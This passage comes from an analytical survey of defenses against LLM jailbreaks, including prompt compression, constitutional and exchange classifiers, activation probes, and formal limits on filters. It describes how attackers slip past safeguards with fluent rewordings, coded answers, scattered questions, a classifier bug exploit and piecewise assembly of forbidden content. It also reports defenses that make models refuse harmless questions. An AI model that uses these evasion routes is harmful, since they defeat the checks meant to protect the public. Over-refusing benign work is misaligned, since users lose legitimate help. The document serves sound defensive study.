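Fine-tuning the target model on the same kinds of prompts helped much less, and PAIR still succeeded on 62.5 percent of prompts on Vicuna. With SemanticSmooth, PAIR's success rate was 20.0 percent on Vicuna, within one prompt of the result for IBProtector, but 40.8 percent on LLaMA-2. SmoothLLM did badly against PAIR, though Liu and colleagues ran it with a single copy of each prompt, which removed its vote across copies. The extractor also helped against three attacks that were not in its training data. Their combined success rate fell from 88.6 to 18.9 percent on Vicuna and from 29.0 to 0.7 percent on LLaMA-2. An attacker who kept revising prompts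 against the defense succeeded on 52 percent of requests to Vicuna.

All of these rates were measured with a list of refusal phrases. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and for PAIR on LLaMA-2 the two measures disagree sharply. The phrase list counted 67.5 percent of the undefended model's answers as successful attacks, but the average harm score was only 1.6. Since explicitly prohibited content scores at least 4, at most about 21 percent of the answers can have contained any. The result for GCG on Vicuna is better supported, because the average harm score also fell, from 4.3 to 1.04.

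One published example shows how scoring by a list of refusal phrases can overstate the defense's success. PAIR had reworded a request until nothing harmful remained and it only asked how a content creator could reach a large audience online. LLaMA-2 gave ordinary marketing advice, which is scored as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. After IBProtector masked the prompt, the model replied that the question was unclear and potentially harmful, and declined to answer. This is scored as a success for the defense, although the model refused a harmless question that it had answered usefully before.

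A model can refuse garbled text without recognizing any harm in it. When Liu and colleagues used random tokens instead of periods as filler, PAIR's success rate fell to 2.5 percent on Vicuna and 1.7 percent on LLaMA-2. But LLaMA-2 then answered only 67.4 percent of quiz questions, compared with 97.0 percent with periods.

### Why a good compressor keeps the harmful part

In a request for a tool to steal credit card details, the words about theft carry information about the expected answer, *Y*, whether *Y* is a refusal or the tool itself. They make a refusal likely in the first case and determine what the tool should do in the second, so a compressor that deleted them would score badly on its objective. The choice of *Y* matters more for the wording around the request. For example, an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure" helps to predict compliance, so a compressor trained toward harmful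 answers would tend to keep it, while one trained toward refusals would tend to remove it.

Liu and colleagues' published examples fit this argument. In a request about stock fraud, the extractor left "to manipulate stock prices for financial gain" intact and scattered periods through the nonsense after it. Vicuna had complied with the original prompt but refused the masked version. The extractor also kept "the theft of credit card information" in a request to LLaMA-2, though LLaMA-2 had already refused that prompt before masking.

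Much of the packaging also survived. One attack cast the model as a hacker working for activists and dictated the first line of its reply. Most of that line and parts of the story were still legible after masking, but Vicuna refused. By two standard measures of text similarity, IBProtector's masked prompts resemble the originals about as closely as prompts with 10 percent of their text randomly changed. The extractor damages the packaging enough to stop it from working, but the masked prompt is still far from a bare statement of the request.

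Researchers also use compression to evaluate jailbreaks, because it can preserve the harmful content. *JailMeter* (2026) applies the information bottleneck to a model's answers, removing the jailbreak's noise and keeping only what answers the malicious question. A judge then uses the compressed text as evidence.

Once compression has exposed a harmful request, something else has to refuse it. As Liu and colleagues write, "the primary defense relies on the target large model itself". The formula for *L*_info also implies this, because training can make a refusal more probable only if some masked version of the prompt causes the target model to refuse. If the model would answer the plain request, the extractor can reduce its loss only by garbling the request until the model apologizes for not understanding it.

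Compression also can't supply evidence that the prompt lacks. Because the compressor works from the prompt alone, information theory guarantees that

I(*Y*; *X*_sub) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

or in words, that the extract is never a better guide to the right answer than the full prompt was. A compressor can make a stated harm easier for the target model to notice. If the sender has a harmful purpose and leaves no trace of it in the text, no extract will reveal it.

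Tests on newer models support the view that the target model determines the outcome. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses on six open models with 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources. The defenses included SemanticSmooth, whose rewrites include summaries, but not IBProtector. The average success rate was 13.3 percent without a defense and 16.0 percent with SemanticSmooth. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defense, and none of the four exceeded 1.5 percent with the rewriting. Rewriting raised the success rate from 24 to 32 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56 to 62.5 percent on IBM's Granite 4.1.

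Pratap and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that a fluent jailbreak leaves "nothing to erase" because its harmful content is the meaning of the prompt itself. One of their own prompts is a long story about stranded survivors that contains a plainly worded question about making an illegal drug. A person could pick out that question in seconds, but a summarizer would probably keep the story too, as happened with the mail-fraud prompt in Ji and colleagues' paper. Removing the story requires a tool that can distinguish a request from its setting.

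### SecurityLingua and the stated intention

Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, set out to build a tool that keeps only a prompt's essential content. Engineers already used prompt compressors to reduce computing costs by dropping words that add little information. Li and colleagues gave one of these, LLMLingua-2, a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks the model to play a late grandmother whose bedtime stories described making napalm. The compressor gave high scores to parts of the story and failed to single out the request. This is unsurprising, since the story's details are hard to guess from the rest of the text.

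SecurityLingua classifies each word as one to preserve or one to discard. A language model of the kind that reads text without writing any turns word *i* into a list of numbers, *hᵢ*, that reflects its meaning in context. A final layer converts this list into two probabilities that sum to 1:

*p*(*xᵢ*) = softmax(*W hᵢ* + *b*)

*W* and *b* are values learned in training. The extract consists of the words whose probability of preservation exceeds 0.5, and Li and colleagues call it the user's true intention. The classifier can only select words from the prompt, so it can't introduce an intention using words the user didn't write.

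Li and colleagues trained the compressor on about 221,000 examples, roughly 122,000 benign and 100,000 malicious. For long prompts, they asked a language model to extract a continuous passage expressing the central intention. For short prompts, they asked it to add extra context and used the original request as the correct extract. A matching program then marked which words of the long version also appeared in the short version, and these marks became the training labels. GPT-4o rejected more than 73.7 percent of the malicious prompts, although it was asked only to find the intention, not to act on it. Mistral Large, a more permissive model, processed nearly all of the prompts GPT-4o had rejected.

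In one jailbreak the paper describes, the user asks the model to imagine itself in a gritty detective novel set in a future where certain goods are forbidden. The user tells it to play a trader who never turns down a mission and to write a plan for selling the goods online, adding that the trade is ethically justified in this world and that any harm is fictional. SecurityLingua reduces this to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". It then states that this is what the user wants in a sentence added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The model still receives the original message unchanged.

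The target model therefore receives both the full story and a plain summary of the request. A real novelist loses nothing from the prompt, unlike with IBProtector, which damages the user's text, and the model can still use the fictional setting. But the added sentence is the same for a novelist and a dealer in stolen goods. It also doesn't specify which goods "these" refers to, and it contains the word "illegal" only because the user wrote it, so someone who called the goods "my stock" throughout would get a much milder summary.

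The added sentence states the intention of the request without telling the model to refuse. It cut the average success rate of four attacks from 35 percent to 1 percent on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which all have extensive refusal training. For a model without such training, the sentence would only repeat the request.

### Whether SecurityLingua is content-agnostic

SecurityLingua acts on more than the form of a prompt, because identifying the intention behind a prompt depends partly on its meaning. It is less clear whether SecurityLingua also judges harm. Li and colleagues describe the compressor as security-aware, with a particular focus on malicious intentions, and nearly half of its training examples came from sources they classed as malicious.

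Training doesn't use that classification, however. The loss compares the classifier's output only with the preserve and discard labels, and the instruction for producing extracts is to state the central intention of a question, with no mention of harm. The procedure is the same for a benign prompt. In one annotation example, a harm judgment almost entered the labels. The user had written about selling goods "not obtained through the legal process", and the language model summarized this as an illegal pawn shop with "stolen goods". Since "stolen" isn't in the user's text, the matching program should find nothing to mark, which keeps the word out of the labels.

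The malicious examples could still affect the classifier indirectly. In most of them, the passage to keep is the harmful one, so the classifier may have learned to give words about crime a high score wherever they occur. It might then extract the burglary from a harmless crime story as if it were the user's request. Some of the data counteracts this, because 81,000 benign examples come from the same collection, WildJailbreak, as 80,000 of the malicious ones. Li and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would give the classifier pairs of prompts with identical stories, one around a harmful request and one around a harmless request, and check whether it isolates both requests equally well.

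On balance, SecurityLingua, which works with meaning, leaves the decision about harm to the target model more completely than IBProtector, which overwrites tokens with periods. If a developer began to allow questions about some controlled substance, SecurityLingua would need no retraining because the correct extract from such a question would stay the same. IBProtector's expected answers to those questions would change from refusals to help.

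Later defenses add the safety judgment that SecurityLingua leaves out. *SAID* (2025) has a model list the core intentions in a prompt, then puts a short prefix before each one to probe whether it is safe. A single alarm triggers the defense, on the reasoning that a missed attack is worse than a cautious refusal. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) adds text to the model's context, as SecurityLingua does, but the text is a safety report with a classification label and a set of risk categories.

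## The case for judging the request: classifiers trained on harm and intent

Removing the packaging from a harmful request helps only if the model then refuses, and some models, such as Alpaca, rarely do. Some developers therefore use a separate classifier to judge the request, the answer or both, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

The argument for this approach is that the harm lies in the meaning. A request for a nerve agent recipe can come in plain English, in French or as a scene in a play. These versions share no feature of form that ordinary questions lack, so a defense that covers all of them has to work with meaning. The argument is stronger when the classifier judges answers. A user can put any story around a request, but the answer is useful only if it contains the recipe in a form the user can understand. A classifier that reads only the answer can't be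 misled by a story in the prompt.

In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much a separate classifier adds. They sent a random sample of prompts from a jailbreaking contest to several versions of a Claude model. The prompts succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a version with no safety training and 14 percent against the ordinary version, so refusal training contributed little. A classifier on the prompts cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding a second classifier on the answers cut it to 0.5 percent. Even without classifiers, the rate was low, probably because many contestants had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything harmful.

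### How Constitutional Classifiers learn what to block

The method begins with a constitution, here a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It permits school chemistry, the safe handling of household products and very general information about chemical weapons.

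Sharma and colleagues turn the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every entry on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Each altered example keeps its original label.
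3. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which they collected from contractors.
4. They train one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

Unlike smoothing, the second step leaves the packaging in place. The researchers train the classifier to give a request the same label however it is packaged.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training examples based on the permitted list, robustness fell by more than 40 percent. This is probably because a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons work needs a higher blocking threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, which lets more attacks through.

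The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. It is instructed to check whether the conversation contains or requests information that "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons". It is also instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the message's content, and any text too garbled to understand. The last two rules concern form, so even this system is partly content-agnostic.

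The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. In training, every answer has a single label, and the estimate at token *t* is

*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) · σ(*z*ₜ) + *ω* · max σ(*z*_τ), over all τ up to *t*

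Here *z*ₜ is the classifier's raw score and σ converts it into a probability. The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches actual use, where one high score permanently cuts off the answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 117 answers revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

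### What the red-teamers achieved

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest prize, $15,000, was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

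None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best contestant answered six questions across all their reports. One report that seemed to succeed completely had exploited a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The most successful contestants mainly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the contestants exploited the grading more than the classifiers. This conclusion fits the long answers better than the rewordings, because a classifier has a real gap if a harmless-looking question can still draw out useful detail.

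To show why six answers out of ten might not be enough, Sharma and colleagues model a weapon as a series of steps that must all succeed. A step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent of the time with a half-detailed one. If an attacker gets full detail on 60 percent of the steps and half detail on the rest, the average chance per step is

0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.77

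A ten-step process would then succeed about 7 percent of the time, versus 60 percent with an unguarded model. The calculation leaves out retries and follow-up questions, so it probably overstates the protection.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer site, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on the chemical-weapons list. In automated tests with kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data, attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 percent of the time with the classifiers. Because the model alone would usually have answered these prompts, the result supports the claim that a classifier works when refusal training fails. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.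 They increased the computation required by 23.7 percent. But the human contestants attacked a far stricter system, not this version.

### Reading the answer in light of the question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had evaded classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately. Some got the model to answer in innocent-sounding code words that the attacker understood but the output classifier could not interpret, because it never saw the prompt. Others scattered a forbidden question through a long harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it.

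Such attacks make the model less useful to the attacker, because a model reasons less well when it has to work in code. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. The difference between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt, then rereads the conversation as the answer grows, so it can interpret code words defined in the prompt. It can also catch a question that was split into pieces once the model starts to assemble them. It needed no new training method, because a standard input classifier worked well when given the answer too.

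They tested this system and two later ones with paid red-teamers, who tried to get answers to eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
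| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older system were universal, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. The exchange classifier had one universal vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

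This comparison is weaker than it looks. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the difference between four and two could easily be chance. The 100 hours come from a single attack. The three newer systems together provide better evidence. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 at the older system's rate. Part of that difference may be due to changes in the questions and prizes between some tests. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools.

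The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by checking all traffic with something much cheaper and sending only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final system, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text:

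*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

*ψ*ₜ contains the activations at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are learned during training. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Suppose a probe is being trained to judge unfinished answers, and two training conversations begin with the same harmless greeting but only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate of harm on the greeting. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*), where *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that look harmless then have little influence, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

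About 5.5 percent of traffic goes on to the full classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make different mistakes, so the combination outperforms either alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but that figure came from a different list of forbidden content. Their rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073 percent, so the improvement in refusals is modest and the main gain is in reduced computation.

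### Separating the goal from the framing

Constitutional Classifiers learn to ignore packaging from many examples. Farzam and colleagues described a prompt as a goal combined with a framing, and they try to separate the two inside the model. They used GPT-4.1 to write thousands of prompts, in sets that keep either the goal or the framing fixed and vary the other. One set asks for help cheating in an online exam, first as a film script and then as a cyberpunk story. Another keeps the same story and changes what the user wants.

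A small network called ReDAct then converts the model's activations for each prompt into two lists of numbers, a goal vector *v*_g and a framing vector *v*_f. Its main training objective is

*L* = *L*_contrastive + 0.5 · *L*_orth + *L*_recon

The first term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and pushes the others apart, and it does the same for framing. The second penalizes overlap between the goal and framing vectors, measured by the average of ⟨*v*_g, *v*_f⟩². The third requires the two vectors together to be enough to rebuild the original activations, which keeps them from discarding anything important.

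FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, uses only the framing vector. It compares a prompt's framing with that of about 1,200 benign prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is more unusual than 95 percent of theirs. The version that uses each model's most informative layer was right 74 to 94 percent of the time across eight small open models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, was right 59 to 75 percent of the time.

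Farzam and colleagues expect FrameShield to work on unfamiliar crimes because it ignores the goal. Their results only partly support this. When they tested it on goal categories missing from the benign reference set, accuracy rose for three models and fell for five, including a drop from 94 to 65 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The framing vector also doesn't fully separate framing from goal. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explain 22 percent of its variation, and differences in goal explain 18 percent. Some of FrameShield's accuracy may therefore come from information about the goal.

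The goal vector is the more interesting output for a defender who wants to judge the request itself. A harm classifier could in principle use it to assess the request without interference from the story, but FrameShield does not use it.

### Harmless twins and reconstructed prompts

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorShield*, argue that it is easier to compare a prompt with a harmless counterpart than to judge it alone. Their system writes several "mirrors" of each prompt, which are sentences with about the same length and grammar but different content. It then compares how the model distributes its attention over the words. For each token *i*, the attention entropy is

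*H*ᵢ = −Σ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token *j*. The value is high when attention is widely spread. If *p* is the prompt and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two mirrors, the test statistic is

RIU = |*H*(*m*₁) − *H*(*m*₂)| / |*H*(*p*) − *H*(*m*₁)|

Suppose the two mirrors differ by 0.20. If the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.22, the ratio is 0.91 and the prompt looks ordinary. If it differs by 0.80, the ratio is 0.25 and MirrorShield treats the prompt as risky. It then simplifies the prompt and asks the model follow-up questions, such as whether the prompt involves sensitive topics, until the ratio rises above a threshold. In a test on 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, a threshold of 0.8 classified 97 percent correctly.

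Across ten attacks, MirrorShield reduced the average success rate from 73.4 to 3.6 percent on Vicuna and from 31.5 to 0.6 percent on Llama 2. The comparison may not detect harm, however. Pu and colleagues define a harmless mirror as one whose sentiment is not negative, so a cheerful request for a bomb recipe would qualify and a sad poem would not. In their tests, removing this requirement raised the success rate of PAIR, the attack that writes fluent prompts, only from 2 to 5.4 percent on Vicuna, whereas the defense stopped working altogether without the length requirement. The ratio seems to measure how far a prompt departs from ordinary sentences of the same shape.

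MirrorShield reduced Vicuna's compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 8 percent to zero. The follow-up question about sensitive topics may explain this, since it requires the model to judge content, but Pu and colleagues did not test plain requests without the follow-up questions.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the test for concealment from the judgment of harm. The test is based on the idea that hidden content tends to get lost in a summary. One language model breaks the prompt into a structured outline, a second call rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third compares the two versions. If someone hides a harmful request in computer code and the outline records only a programming exercise, the rebuilt prompt will contain only that exercise, and the comparison will show that something is missing. The first model doesn't have to see through the disguise,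 because the test detects what the outline leaves out.

A separate semantic audit asks directly whether the original prompt is unsafe. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check fails. Yin and colleagues tested each check alone on Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model:

| Version | All attacks | Role-play prompts | Code-based prompts | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 23.7% | 42.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
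| Structural check only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Semantic audit only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3.3% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The structural check nearly eliminated the code-based attacks but did almost nothing against role-play, where the harmful request is stated openly and remains in the summary. This is good evidence that stopping harmful requests written in fluent language requires judging what they mean. But a third of the role-play prompts still succeeded under the audit, which is evidence that asking a general-purpose model for that judgment is not enough.

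The role-play result for the two checks combined is puzzling. The structural check alone lowered the success rate of those attacks by only about half a percentage point, yet the rate fell by nearly eight points when the check was added to the audit. Chance or an unreported difference between the versions may explain this.

DoubtProbe added only 5 percent to response times because its checks run while the model is writing. The increase in computation is larger, since each prompt needs four extra calls to a large model. When attackers could revise their prompts against the defense, the most effective method succeeded 22 percent of the time.

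### Subject, answer and purpose

The main objection to judging the request is that a classifier can recognize only the kinds of harm in its training data, and that learning a list of forbidden subjects doesn't teach it to understand intent. The clearest support comes from the 2025 paper. To keep the chemical-weapons classifiers focused, Sharma and colleagues trained them to treat everything outside the list as harmless, and their examples of harmless content include planning an assassination, creating a phishing scam and hacking into hospitals. The classifiers worked as intended, and other safeguards could cover those crimes, but the classifiers had not learned a general concept of harm.

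Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a model without safety training than from one with it, probably because the safety-trained model had already learned a general concept of harm that conflicted with the list. It might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for example, when the list forbids only those connected with chemical weapons.

The title of United Nations University's post about the 2026 system, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, describes such classifiers as understanding intent. That description conflates three things a classifier might detect. A forbidden subject is a topic, such as nerve agents. A harmful answer contains information that would help someone cause harm, such as a working production method. A malicious purpose is the person's plan to use the answer to cause harm.

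A request's subject, its answer and the asker's purpose often differ in whether they are harmful. A historian who asks why a government abandoned its nerve agents raises a forbidden subject, but a good answer would give a poisoner no practical help. A chemist who develops antidotes may need a dangerous answer for a good purpose. A stalker who asks when a certain office closes has a malicious purpose, but neither the subject nor the answer would trigger any filter.

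| System | Forbidden subject | Harmful answer | Malicious purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional input classifier | Yes, if listed | No | No |
| Constitutional output classifier | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed | No |
| Exchange classifier | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed, including some coded answers | No |
| FrameShield | No | No | No, only unusual framing |
| MirrorShield | Only through follow-up questions | No | No, only unusual attention patterns |
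| DoubtProbe | Yes, through its audit | No | Only if the prompt reveals it |

The Constitutional Classifiers are meant to judge more than a request's subject, because the list forbids particular activities and permits general information about the same chemicals. In practice, they sometimes judge by subject anyway. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a standard chemistry exam but 26 percent from a graduate-level one, evidently because they could not reliably distinguish advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the problem is partly due to limited ability.

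Anthropic's recent products rely more openly on the subject of a request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic used a "very broad biology classifier" at launch so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower classifier. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, because its classifiers pass cybersecurity queries to that model. Without those classifiers, the underlying model scores far higher. The test questions came from evaluators with no criminal purpose, so the classifiers were responding to the questions' subject. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to keep blocking some benign and borderline security work as a safety margin.

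The categories reflect company policy as well as danger to the public. Anthropic's support pages describe separate classifiers for biology, distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and the development of advanced language models. A developer can add a category by writing a new list and generating new training data, which is much quicker than collecting examples by hand, but someone has to think of the category first.

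Supporters of these classifiers can reply that purpose is the wrong thing to detect. Anyone can claim to be a novelist or a researcher, so a classifier that gave weight to such claims would be easy to deceive. If an answer would let a novice make a nerve agent, the system should withhold it from nearly everyone, almost regardless of their reasons. This reply is convincing for weapons that could kill thousands of people, since few users have a legitimate need for the details, but less so for computer security, where defenders and attackers need much of the same information every day.

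When two people send identical prompts, as with the novelist and the burglar, a classifier can't tell them apart by reading meaning more accurately. The deciding evidence has to come from outside the message, such as who sent it or what else that person has requested.

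## The case that no filter of single messages can be complete

Several groups of theorists have offered proofs that a filter checking one message at a time, without any such outside evidence, cannot block everything harmful and let everything else through. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some establish much less than their titles suggest.

### Semantic and syntactic censorship

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use "censorship" for any method of restricting the text that enters or leaves a model. The provider chooses a set *P* of permitted texts. The filter passes a text unchanged if it is in *P* and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer."

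Censorship is semantic if membership in *P* depends on what a text means, as with a rule against explaining how to commit a crime. It is syntactic if membership depends on a pattern in the text, as with a rule against any word on a list of slurs. Harm classifiers are an attempt at semantic censorship. Perplexity filters are close to syntactic censorship, because a computer can always work out whether a prompt exceeds the threshold, regardless of what the prompt means.

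### Why no filter can judge every program

A provider may want to block the harmful programs that a language model writes. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice prevents any filter from doing this perfectly. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

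The argument works by contradiction. Suppose there were a perfect checker for programs that delete a user's files. For any harmless program A, we could write a program B that runs A and then deletes the files. B is harmful if A eventually finishes and harmless if A runs forever, so the checker's result for B would show whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in general, so the perfect checker can't exist.

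As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not strictly apply to real models, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also covers only programs, but a highlighted summary in the conference version of the paper, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), states more broadly that whether to censor text based on its meaning is undecidable. The proof doesn't support that claim for text in general, since a chemist can judge a recipe for a poison without solving Turing's problem.

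Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter for its answers exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that take some harmful action. Every filter for such a ban misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

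However, a filter could misjudge infinitely many texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones at less than that rate. This filter stores a finite list of the most likely answers, passes those that are permitted and blocks everything else. If answers have a maximum length, a complete list of correct verdicts exists in principle. Nobody could compile it, but for practical reasons, not because of the theorem.

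### Answers in code

In the 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does hold for texts of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the answer must permit either everything or nothing.

Suppose a provider permits a poem and forbids a recipe. Some reversible code turns the recipe into the poem. A filter that checks only the poem can't detect whether the recipient has that code, so to be safe it must block the poem. The same reasoning applies to every other text.

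This proof treats every possible code as one that a user might have. But a user would already need the recipe to set up a code that turns it into this particular poem. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to rely on general-purpose codes, which can be set up without knowing the answer. Text in such a code often looks strange, and the instructions for using it appear in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer. The theorem is therefore a good argument for Anthropic's move from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier, but a weak argument against classifiers in general.

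### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

The most important argument in the 2023 paper needs no codes and no theory of computation. A complex text consists of parts and a structure that combines them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

The whole, *w*, may be forbidden even though every part *e*ᵢ is permitted. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its individual functions have ordinary uses. A user can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them privately. The filter never receives the structure *S*, which may exist only in the user's head.

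Classifying single messages more accurately can't solve this, because the filter already classified every message correctly. A syntactic filter has the same weakness. Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a system that can give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Each answer can still convey one bit, so at eight bits per character, 2,000 characters of forbidden text would take 16,000 answers. This would be very slow, and it assumes that no filter blocks the user's instructions. But it shows that a system with more than one possible answer can't guarantee secrecy if it answers without limit.

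The argument also requires a user who knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Every forbidden text is made of letters of the alphabet, but the letters don't help someone who doesn't already know the text. The danger is greatest when the user understands the overall plan but lacks the specialist knowledge the parts contain. Glukhov and colleagues say that this risk has to be assessed case by case.

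Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censorship is a computer security problem that better classifiers alone can't solve. Security engineers often face problems with no complete solution, and they limit the damage by controlling who can access what. Glukhov and colleagues propose labeling users and sources of text as trusted or untrusted, then restricting the data and tools that untrusted text can affect. These rules can give guarantees because they depend on a text's source, which a computer can track, rather than its meaning.

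### How leakage adds up

If each permitted answer can contribute to a forbidden one, a provider needs to know how much it contributes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how far an answer moves an attacker toward the truth. If the attacker gave the correct forbidden answer a probability of *p* before the conversation and *p*′ after it, the leakage is

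*p*′ · ln(*p*′/*p*)

When an attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is 0.9 · ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still has little idea of the answer. Expected impermissible information leakage sums this quantity over all forbidden answers and averages it over the model's possible replies.

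A (*k*, *ε*) censorship mechanism is a defense that keeps expected leakage at or below *ε* over any *k* questions. The limit must hold for the most revealing set of questions and for every attacker in a specified class. A filter that judges each message alone can at best limit the leakage from each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total then satisfies

total leakage ≤ *kε* + *D*

where *D* measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the forbidden fact is fixed. If they are independent in this sense, *D* is zero and the limit simply grows with the number of questions.

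When the answers complement each other, *D* can matter more than *kε*. Suppose a secret digit is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either random digit alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, so it leaks nothing and *ε* is zero. Together they reveal the secret, a leakage of ln 10, or about 2.3, all of which comes from *D*. The provider could assume that every user already has one of the random digits, but would then have to withhold both from everyone.

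Glukhov and colleagues also design a mechanism that meets a given limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The right setting is

*t* = *ε* / (the most that any single answer could leak)

or 1, if that is smaller. As an invented example, let the most revealing answer leak 0.1, let the provider tolerate a total of 0.5, and let *D* be zero.

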